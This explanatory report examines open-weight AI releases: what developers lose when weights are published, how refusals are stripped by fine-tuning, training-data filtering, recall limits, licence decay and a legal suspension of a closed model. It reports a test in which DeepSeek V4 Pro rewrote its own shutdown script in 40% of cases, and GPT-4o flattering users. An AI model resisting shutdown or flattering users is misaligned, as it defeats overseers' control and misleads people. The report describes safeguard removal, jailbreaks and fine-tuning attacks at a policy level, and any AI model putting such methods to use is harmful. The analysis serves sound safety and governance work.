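# Open-weight AI releases, safety oversight and the dissolution of safety teams

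## What is an open-weight release, and what is safety oversight?

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model does. Anyone can then download the model, run it and change it. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China publish their main models this way, and Amazon, Meta and OpenAI in the United States publish some of theirs. A closed model is available only through the servers of its developer or a partner.

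The choice to release weights openly affects safety oversight, which is the ability of a developer, outside researchers or a government to test a model, watch its use, and correct or stop it. Within a developer, much of this work is done by safety teams, which are named groups of staff whose main job is to study, measure or limit the harm the company's models could do. Several large developers have dissolved or shrunk such teams since 2023.

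### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model breaks text into short units (tokens), turns them into lists of numbers, and multiplies those lists by successive grids of numbers called weights to produce a probability for every possible next token. Training starts with random weights. The training program compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, adjusts the weights slightly to give that token a higher probability, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Further rounds of training shape how the model behaves with users, including whether it refuses a dangerous request. Refusals depend on the same weights as the rest of the model's behavior, so someone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

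Fine-tuning is more training of this kind, starting from finished weights and using a much smaller set of chosen examples. A hospital might use medical notes, or a university might use text in a language the developer neglected. Fine-tuning can be inexpensive because the user doesn't have to change every weight. In a widely used method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the original grid W, with d rows and k columns, stays fixed. The user trains two thin grids, B (d × r) and A (r × k), and adds their product: W′ = W + BA. With a 4,096 × 4,096 grid and r = 8, the user trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

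People can also modify a model through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on smaller machines, and pruning, which deletes some of the weights (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*). Some closed developers also let customers fine-tune their models, but on the developer's servers and within limits the developer sets.

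Downloading a large model is much easier than running it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion weights, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Even at half a byte each, the weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. A user without specialised hardware has to rent it or use the model through a company that hosts it.

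### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

Most of these models are not open source, although news coverage often describes them that way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, prefer "open-weight" because most developers withhold the training code and data. Open-source software also usually comes with a licence that imposes few conditions on users. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. It reports that none supplied the account of the training data that the definition requires, although it also describes a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together.

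Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is a typical case. Amazon withheld the training data and code, and it requires a separate agreement with any company that sells access to AI models and whose group earns more than $20 million a year (IBTimes Australia, *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo*, 2026). The missing data matters more for oversight than the licence does. Without the data, outsiders struggle to tell whether a model scored well on a test because the questions were in its training text.

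Bengio and colleagues arrange the options on a scale, which the table below summarizes. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software send requests to a model.

| Arrangement | What users can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing: the developer keeps the model to itself | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular app or website | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
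| API access | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model through the API | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download, run and change the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code | Also study the training itself, sometimes under licence limits | BLOOM (BigScience) |

A model can fit two rows of the table at once. Amazon sells access to Ergo through its cloud service, Bedrock, and also offers it for download, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. A model can also move down the table over time. According to an announcement on its product site, Kimi, Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. It released them by that date on Hugging Face, a site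 for sharing models.

In a staged release, the developer deliberately widens access in steps. Vetted users get access first, then wider groups, and the public download comes last, if at all. The developer can stop at any stage before the download but cannot undo the release afterwards. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat this irreversibility as a defining feature of open weights.

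### Releases by large developers

- 2019: OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages, smaller versions first and the largest in November, because it was worried about misuse.
- Early 2023: Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for it. Copies soon circulated publicly, and Kapoor and colleagues cite the release as a demonstration that limits on users are hard to enforce.
- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Many Chinese labs had until then built on Meta's Llama, and the release shocked investors enough to give the chip maker Nvidia the largest one-day loss in US stock market history, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) recounts.
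- August 2025: OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since GPT-2.
- July 2026: Moonshot released Kimi K3.
- August 2026: Z.AI, another Chinese developer, announced a staged release of GLM-5.3. Security partners tested it first, broader and API access followed, and the full weights came last. (This is the company's own account, in the framework that its staff wrote with Concordia AI, a safety and governance organisation.) Meta released Muse Glimmer in the same month.

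Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is currently the strongest open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that puts several years of releases on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323. The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A publicly available closed model had first reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. For Ergo, the lag was 175 days.

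The gap may be larger than those lags suggest, since developers can keep stronger models private. It also varies by task, which a single index doesn't show. In the comparison Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on the coding test DeepSWE, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71.2, but on Terminal-Bench Science it scored 35.7 to Astra's 67.9. Amazon ran these tests itself and had no obvious reason to favor either rival.

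### The four parts of safety oversight

Pre-release review consists of the tests and decisions a developer completes before it publishes a model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's claim that it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company's figures, as given by Metro Libre, suggest a real but modest effect. The published version solved 81% of the problems in one cybersecurity test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. A review can therefore change a model without removing the ability that worried the reviewers.

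A developer that hosts a model can still control how people use it after release by filtering requests and answers, monitoring usage and closing accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts after it found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. When someone runs a downloaded copy on their own machine, there is no account for the developer to close.

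Publishing a model's weights tends to help outside researchers scrutinize it. With a closed model, academics, auditors and journalists can examine only what the developer allows, and some research on a model's internal workings is impossible without the weights. Kapoor and colleagues caution that access to weights makes certain investigations possible but does not ensure that anyone carries them out.

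Governments can require tests and incident reports, penalise a company, or forbid a release. Under the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice, providers of openly licensed general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, try to break their safeguards, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, according to Tse and colleagues. Anyone who modifies such a model heavily enough also becomes a provider. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wants model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules and specify prohibited uses. Policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

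All of these powers are easier to use against a known developer than against the many people who may hold a derivative (a modified copy, often republished by someone else). Bengio and colleagues consider it unsettled who should be responsible for harm that such a copy causes.

### Kinds of safety team

Companies use the word "safety" for at least five sorts of work, and the loss of each has different consequences.

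Alignment researchers look for ways to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, and to detect when they don't. Much of what they produce is methods and papers. If a company closes its alignment team, its next model may be just as safe as it would have been otherwise. Any loss of safety may appear several models later, or not at all if the research wasn't going to produce useful results.

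Dangerous-capability evaluators work much closer to a release. They measure how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, for example. For an open-weight model, they need worst-case testing, in which they modify the model as a capable misuser would and measure it again. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss and reported that versions fine-tuned for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability, as Bengio and colleagues note. If an evaluation team is disbanded and nobody takes over its work, the gap can affect the next release.

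Misuse enforcement teams investigate abuse, adjust filters and ban accounts. Nearly all their tools are on the company's servers, so dissolving such a team could seriously weaken oversight of a large hosted service but have little effect on oversight of a model that people run on their own computers.

Ethics or responsible-AI teams mostly deal with harms that don't require an especially capable model, such as bias, privacy violations and unfair treatment. Such a team might never test for weapons knowledge. Closing it still means a loss of safety work, but is little evidence of whether anyone is checking for catastrophic misuse.

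Mission or policy advisers study what the company, or society, should prepare for. They may run no tests and have no power to delay a model's release. A company that disbands them loses advice, and possibly its most persistent internal critics, but keeps every formal check before release.

Real teams mix these functions, and their names don't reliably show what they do. A company can also break up a team and move its members into product groups, where they keep running the same tests. So a headline about a dissolved safety team doesn't show which work, if any, has stopped.

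### Why open weights and safety teams belong together

If an evaluator misses a dangerous ability in a closed model, enforcement staff may notice people exploiting it, and the company can add a filter or withdraw the model. Once a company has published a model's weights, every copy has that ability, and the company can't make anyone install a correction. Pre-release review therefore matters more for open-weight models.

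Tse and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. They want developers to focus on safeguards that take effect before release or still work afterward, and they would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Z.AI, whose staff co-wrote the framework, publishes open weights itself, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate the burden.

However, the argument is about the quality of the review, and a named safety team is only one way to provide it. The framework calls for risk committees, review boards and audits with full access to the weights. A company could in principle staff all of these without a department called "safety". Having such a department also doesn't guarantee that the company will act on what its evaluators find.

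## Which controls does a developer lose when it publishes weights?

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses every safeguard that runs on its own servers, because a downloaded copy doesn't use those servers. These safeguards include filters on requests and answers, records of what people asked, and the power to close an account. Safeguards trained into the model come with the download, but anyone who has the weights can change them, so the protection these safeguards give depends on how hard they are to remove.

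### One harmful request

Suppose someone asks a closed model how to produce a biological toxin. An input filter, often a smaller AI model trained to spot dangerous topics, checks the request first and may block it. If the request gets through, the main model may refuse, as its developer trained it to do. If the model answers anyway, an output filter checks the text as it appears and can cut the answer off.

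The service can also log the exchange. A single question about toxins may come from a student, but forty related questions from one account in a week would give staff a reason to investigate. They can close the account and, if the case is serious, report the user to the authorities. Anthropic has banned and reported accounts over possible biological weapons work. Some developers also check a customer's identity before granting access.

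A host can adjust these controls at any time. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested which risky biology requests models refuse, and scores changed from one day to the next. SecureBio takes this as evidence that hosts keep modifying their safeguards.

Now suppose the same person downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machine.

| Control | What remains with a downloaded copy |
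|---|---|
| Customer check | Nothing, if the download is open to everyone |
| Input filter | At most a filter that the developer supplies with the weights and the user can switch off |
| Trained refusal | Present in the original download, but the user can remove it or find a copy without it |
| Output filter | At most an optional one, as with the input filter |
| Logging | Any record stays on the user's machine |
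| Account ban | Nothing, because there is no account |
| Report to authorities | The developer has seen nothing to report, though other people may notice the user's plans |

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who has the weights can trivially disable filters outside the model. These filters can still be worth publishing. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute recommends them against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and for honest companies that want ready-made safeguards in their products.

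The developer also loses control over whether the model's output carries a hidden mark. A hosted service can add one to the images or text it generates, which helps others identify them later. Tse and colleagues point out that someone running a local copy can leave the mark out, which makes it harder to trace a disinformation campaign or enforce a labeling law.

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can filter, log and ban much as the original developer could. Tse and colleagues argue that misuse of the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors because the hardware and expertise are expensive. This limits the risk from a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but much less so for models small enough to run on a good home computer. The limit also depends on the hosts, since a user banned by one company can move to a less careful one or rent machines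 and run the model privately.

DeepSeek used both kinds of safeguard with R1. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), which uses R1 as a case study, describes server-side filters in DeepSeek's official app that interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Those filters don't come with the weights, but the model's training to avoid such subjects does. Independent groups edited the weights and reported that the new versions answered political questions without refusing and scored about as well as before on standard tests. Many people would welcome that change, but the same access lets someone remove a refusal to help with weapons.

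### Why the knowledge stays

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. If the pretraining text includes virology papers and chemistry manuals, the model learns from them. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data. It makes the model more likely to refuse a request that looks dangerous, but the model can keep the facts it would need to answer. It also needs some knowledge of a subject to recognize that a request is dangerous.

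Removing a model's refusals usually leaves its knowledge in place. It also takes little effort, because published software automates much of the work. A person who can't use that software can download a model that someone else has already altered.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured this effect in Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. To measure compliance, they put together 1,111 dangerous questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and counted how often each model answered. To measure knowledge, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related but mostly harmless facts, which models rarely refuse. They then multiplied the two results:

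effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

On the biology questions, most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95% and hardly changed accuracy, which was about 55% for the smallest model and 85% for the largest. Multiplying compliance by accuracy would give these two models scores of 0.52 and 0.81 at 95% compliance, compared with less than 0.05 for both at 5%.

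The difference between the original and altered versions, called the safety gap, grew with model size in both families. A developer that tested only the original versions would have missed this, because those versions scored low at almost every size.

The score is a rough proxy and may overstate the danger, because a model that does well on harmless multiple-choice questions may do worse when someone asks for a working plan. The models also had fairly simple safeguards. Developers have tried training methods that make refusals harder to remove, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that people can undo the current ones in minutes. After their refusals were removed, some models gave answers to harmless trivia questions that rated 10 to 30 percentage points worse, while others did almost as well as before.

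### Tests of published models

Financial Times reporters, working with the AI safety group Alice, removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. The reporters' article also appeared in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

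The article doesn't say how many prompts were used or include an expert assessment of the answers, so it is stronger evidence that the models would answer than that their answers would help an attacker. Llama 3.3 was also an easy target. Dombrowski and colleagues had found that its unaltered 70-billion-weight version complied with dangerous requests much more often than other Llama models.

The creator of one removal tool told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and downloads overstate the number of users because one person can download many copies. But Casper and colleagues also count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. They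 report actual harm from altered image models, which have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Google replied that the problem affects all open models and that it evaluates its own rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it doesn't release models it considers a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Neither Google nor the person close to Meta claimed that refusals would remain in place after publication. Both approaches depend on the company correctly judging, before release, what the model could do without refusals.

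Comparisons between open and closed models can be harder to interpret. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, compared Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and other closed models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind on cyber and biology tasks but refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it received. (Dual-use work has both beneficial and harmful applications.)

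However, SaferAI ran GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's hosted service, where the company could have filtered requests and blocked answers. The result therefore reflects the safeguards Z.ai chose more than the controls it lost by publishing the weights. "None" also applies only to SaferAI's tasks. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, had a milder result: GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. CAISI added that users who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards.

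Monitoring, filters and user bans all require control over access, which a developer gives up when it publishes a model's weights, according to the UK AI Security Institute. In 2026 the institute tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on narrow cyber tasks and found it about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. Safeguards largely didn't impede the tests.

DeepSeek commissioned a broader test of its V4 Pro model from Concordia AI, the Beijing organization that co-wrote the risk framework with Z.ai. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek had no veto over the findings and that the testers' fee didn't depend on the results. The testers found substantial safety improvements between the April and August versions, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas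 de desativação* (2026). But they warned that the improvements rest on safeguards that a technically skilled user can bypass.

*DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in tests without added guardrails, the model rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases. The tests were scripted and concern whether a model accepts being switched off, not whether it helps with a weapon. But they show why a tester should examine a model without the provider's protections, since anyone who downloads it can run it that way. Concordia's test was also black-box, meaning that the testers sent requests and studied the responses without altering the weights, so it can't establish how the model would behave after hostile fine-tuning.

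### Filtering the training data

The most durable countermeasure so far is to remove hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. If someone removes such a model's refusals, it still lacks the knowledge to answer hazardous questions. To add that knowledge, an attacker has to find the hazardous material and train the model on it, which takes more expertise than removing refusals.

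O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, and for some of them they removed material related to biological threats from the training data. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

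The UK AI Security Institute describes filtering as more than ten times as effective against this kind of attack as defenses added after training. Casper and colleagues estimate that filtering takes less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, although their filter also discarded many harmless documents.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use hazardous information supplied with the request, for example through a search tool. An attacker who already has the right paper can paste it in and ask for an explanation. Filtering therefore helps most when the information is hard to find, or when the attacker doesn't know what to look for. A hosted service could also screen documents and search results, but the owner of a downloaded copy has no reason to.

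Filtering has had mixed results in other models. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues that found the filtering ineffective. Differences in method may explain the mixed results, but outsiders struggle to compare methods because developers rarely publish how much data they removed. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science or engineering than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity.

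Nobody yet knows how well the *Deep Ignorance* results carry over to the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the models in that study, and a larger model may learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. It might also infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. Filtering mistakes are expensive because a developer may discover them only at the end of a long training run and might then have to start again.

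Cyber skills are especially difficult to filter. A model can be a good translator or programmer without knowing how to make a pathogen spread, but finding a security flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it. A filter strict enough to remove the ability to attack could also damage the ability to defend, and Casper and colleagues treat the problem as unsolved. Consistent with this, cutting hacking data lowered the cybersecurity score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro only modestly.

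Kawin Ethayarajh, who studies applied AI at the University of Chicago, raised another objection in the Irish Times article. A model trained without dangerous material might be too "naive" to detect when someone is using it maliciously. This weakness seems acceptable when a determined attacker downloads the model, because the attacker would remove its refusals anyway. It is a bigger problem for an honest company that builds a product on the model and relies on it to recognize suspicious requests from customers.

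### How closed controls fail

Closed models don't reliably withhold dangerous help either. Users can jailbreak them by wording a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. Skilled groups have bypassed the safeguards of the most advanced closed models, as the Financial Times reporters acknowledged.

Still, a jailbreak gives an attacker less than a stripped copy does, because the developer can watch for it, block it once staff understand it, and close the accounts that use it. The attacker then has to find another jailbreak. Someone with a stripped copy can ask as many questions as they like without the developer seeing them.

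Hosted fine-tuning is a more serious weakness, because it lets customers change a closed model's behavior as well as its instructions. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues showed that, for less than a dollar, they could remove much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Casper and colleagues note that several later studies also found weaknesses in such services. A developer that sells fine-tuning therefore gives up part of the advantage of keeping its weights private. It can recover some of that advantage by inspecting customers' training data, filtering the altered model's answers, or not offering fine-tuning for its most capable models.

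If the weights are stolen, the developer loses the advantage over whoever holds the copy. A thief can do everything that a downloader can, and if the thief posts the weights online, so can everyone else, as happened once copies of Meta's LLaMA circulated. But publication is certain to give everyone the weights, whereas a company can reduce the chance of theft through better security, and a thief may prefer to keep a valuable model private.

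These failures narrow the gap between open and closed models most for capable attackers. A state intelligence agency might be able to jailbreak a closed model repeatedly or steal its weights, so publication may add little to what it can already do. A person with modest skills is more likely to give up when a hosted model refuses, or to attract attention by trying repeatedly. Such a person can avoid both the refusals and the monitoring if someone else has published a version that has no safeguards and runs on ordinary hardware.

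How much oversight a developer loses also depends on how it would have used its control. SecureBio found the strongest guardrails in a handful of highly capable closed models, and wide variation among the others. A company that filters carefully and investigates abuse gives up much more oversight by publishing its weights than one whose hosted model already answers nearly everything, although the second company also loses the chance to introduce better controls later.

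## Can a released model be recalled?

A developer can't recall a released open-weight model because it has no way to delete copies that other people hold, though it can make the model harder to find. Casper and colleagues put downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. They contrast it with GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI was able to roll back to a previous version. OpenAI did so because outside testers found that the model, after an April 2025 update, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

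Partial remedies do exist. They work mainly on people who are willing to cooperate, or who get the model through a company that is.

### Deleting files and removing copies

The simplest step is to delete the model's files from its official page, which stops new downloads from there. The company Runway did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION, an index of online images behind several image generators, contained links to child sexual abuse imagery. It also named an older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit images. LAION withdrew its index immediately, but the model stayed on Hugging Face until Runway removed it in August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

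Runway called removing the model a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining. A researcher at Berkeley had asked the company days earlier why the model was still public, so it's unclear whether Runway meant the removal as a safety recall.

Either way, the model remained easy to get. It still circulates widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face itself hosted pages that kept it available. ZXC172's page, *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, points to a file with the same hash as Runway's original. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so matching hashes show that two files are identical. Another user, flishh, describes the page *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* as a mirror of the withdrawn one.

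A developer can also ask platforms to remove other people's copies. Meta tried this in March 2023, after someone posted a download link for LLaMA on the forum 4chan. At the time, Meta restricted the model to approved researchers. Meta sent copyright takedown requests, and Vice reported that at least one flagged page on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline. After receiving one notice that month (Meta, 2023), GitHub acted against a network of 403 repositories, because Meta alleged that all or most of the copies infringed its rights as much as the first one.

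One request can clear hundreds of copies from a cooperative site, but people were also sharing LLaMA by torrent, as CyberScoop reported. In a torrent, users' computers send pieces of the file to one another, so Meta had no company to send a notice to, and the file remains available as long as some users keep sharing it.

Removing models from one platform can also lead users to move them to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models depicting real people, and gave uploaders a short period before deletion. According to 404 Media, users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found thousands still there more than a week after that report. The advance notice was fair to uploaders, but it also gave people time to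 make copies.

### Ending the licence

A developer often cannot withdraw permission to use a model because it has already granted that permission permanently. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that 61.4% of the top 500 models carry permissive licences, which let people use, change and republish them for almost any purpose. Apache 2.0 alone covers 223 of the 500. Its copyright grant is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", and it does not let the developer forbid particular uses downstream. The developer can release its next version under stricter terms, but anyone can keep using the old version under its original terms.

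Some licences forbid certain uses, such as surveillance, and let the developer end the rights of anyone who breaks the terms. The developer still has to discover the breach, identify who is responsible and persuade a court to act. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says the enforceability of such terms is often limited, and treats the availability of the weights as the more pressing concern.

People who build on a modified copy may not know that a restriction exists. When someone fine-tunes a model, most of its abilities carry over, but the licence terms remain visible only if that person restates them on the new model's page.

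In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly those terms disappear. They collected the public records of 2.14 million model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified about 1.03 million links between a model and its derivative. They then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with ethical-use restrictions through up to ten steps of modification. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about 35% would still show one after two steps and 20% after three.

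Xu and colleagues also checked whether the public records of a model and its ancestors were complete enough to determine which terms applied. The records were complete enough for only 38% of models one step from the original. The share was higher at some of the next few steps but fell to 9% at the seventh. Xu and colleagues call the seventh step the "governance horizon", the depth at which no more than 20% of models are still auditable.

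The study covers one platform at one time and measures only public evidence. A restriction may still legally bind someone who can't see it, and a missing label doesn't show that anyone has misused the model. But a developer that wanted to end the licence of every derivative would have trouble even working out whom to notify.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss when people build models into applications. When a model had a licence written for AI models, which often restricts uses, the application kept that licence in only 4.2% of cases. Of 321 applications that used the programming model StarCoder and had a known licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's licence category. The sample consisted of popular models whose makers declare their training data, so the rate could be higher or lower for less well-documented models.

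Openness alone doesn't explain the loss. Xu and colleagues found that strict licence terms in Python software packages weakened over the first two steps but then roughly levelled off. A package includes a machine-readable list of the other packages it needs, whereas a set of weights does not. In a simulation, requiring licence declarations from three-quarters of the undocumented models moved the horizon from seven steps to about 20 on average, with a wide range. Such declarations would make restrictions easier to find, but a developer would still have to enforce them.

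### Issuing a corrected version

Releasing a corrected version can work well for honest users. A hospital that learns of a flaw in its model has good reason to install a better one. But the developer can't make anyone install it, and Tse and colleagues warn that when many products depend on the same few models, one uncorrected flaw can cause failures in all those products.

Updating a derivative also takes work. Someone who fine-tuned the original with LoRA trained the two thin grids to fit the old weights. If the developer changes those weights, the grids may no longer work properly, and that person may have to repeat the training and testing. A small company might put this off, and a derivative's creator may have lost interest in it.

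A corrected version does not prevent deliberate misuse. If it lacks a dangerous ability, people who want that ability will keep the old version.

### Legal orders and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

A government order can remove a closed model from use almost at once. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government applied export controls to it and to the less restricted Mythos 5. It did so after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

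Anthropic then trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, about 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

The suspension was possible because every authorised copy ran on servers that belonged to Anthropic or its partners. The order was aimed at foreign nationals but also cut off Americans, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one.

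The order may not have prevented much harm. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. Those models included Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a family of open-weight models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this finding, but if it is correct, the government withdrew a closed model while people could still get the same help from an open one.

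A similar order against an open-weight model could stop the developer from distributing it and force platforms and hosting companies under the government's jurisdiction to remove it. This would probably end most commercial use of the model in that country. Copies abroad would remain, and a person running the model privately could ignore the order with little chance of detection.

Governments can act more effectively before release, when only one company has the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that British and American government bodies have recognised restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards, but finds no clear procedure for deciding when to restrict it.

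### Tracing derivatives

Platforms could remove copies more thoroughly if they could recognise them, but a hash matches only exact copies. The Stable Diffusion archive also links to a quantised version, which has a different hash but should produce nearly the same images.

Developers are therefore interested in fingerprints, identifying patterns meant to survive changes to the weights and show which model a derivative came from. Watermarks, which are hidden marks in a model's output, have a related purpose. Tse and colleagues consider both harder to maintain in open-weight models than in hosted ones. Fine-tuning or directly editing the weights can remove a mark, and an attacker with a local copy can keep trying until it's gone.

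A reliable fingerprint would still help platforms block re-uploads and help investigators establish which model someone had used in an attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing harmful models among its priorities, since nobody can rely on prevention alone once weights are public. But checking for a fingerprint requires a copy of the model or its output, and finding a copy on a private computer doesn't let the developer delete it.

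### The cost of being unable to undo a release

A developer that can't recall a model has a stronger reason to delay publishing it. A simple calculation shows how much stronger.

Suppose people will use a model for T periods, and publishing its weights adds a benefit b in each period. With probability p, the model is dangerous and causes a loss l in each period that it is public. After the first period, the developer learns whether the model is dangerous, even if it has not yet published the weights.

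If the developer publishes immediately and can't undo the release, the expected value is:

Tb − pTl

If it waits one period and publishes only a safe model, the expected value is:

(1 − p)(T − 1)b

Waiting is therefore better when:

pTl > b(1 + p(T − 1))

Now suppose recall works. The developer can publish immediately and withdraw the model after one period if it proves dangerous, which gives:

b − pl + (1 − p)(T − 1)b

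This is the value of waiting plus b − pl, the expected net benefit of the first period. Waiting is better only if the first period does more harm than good on average, or l > b/p.

With T = 10, b = 1 and p = 0.05, a developer that can't recall its model should wait if the loss per period is more than 2.9 times the benefit. If it can recall the model, it should wait only if the loss is more than 20 times the benefit. The table gives the expected value of each choice for three sizes of loss.

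| Loss per period (l) | Publish now, no recall | Wait one period | Publish now, recall works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.00 | 8.55 | 9.45 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.55 | 9.05 |
| 25 | −2.50 | 8.55 | 8.30 |

If the loss is 10, a careful developer is 0.5 worse off when it cannot recall the model, because it has to wait. A developer that publishes anyway is about 4 worse off.

Takedowns and licence changes amount to a partial recall. At a loss of 10, withdrawal would have to end about 88% of later use for immediate publication to be as good as waiting. This assumes that harmful and harmless use fall by the same proportion. In practice, harmful use would probably fall less, because people who want a dangerous model have more reason to keep it.

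The calculation also assumes that the developer learns something by waiting. Tests or limited access might reveal the danger, but some problems appear only after many people have used a model. If the delay exposed only half of dangerous models, the threshold would rise from 2.9 to about 4.5.

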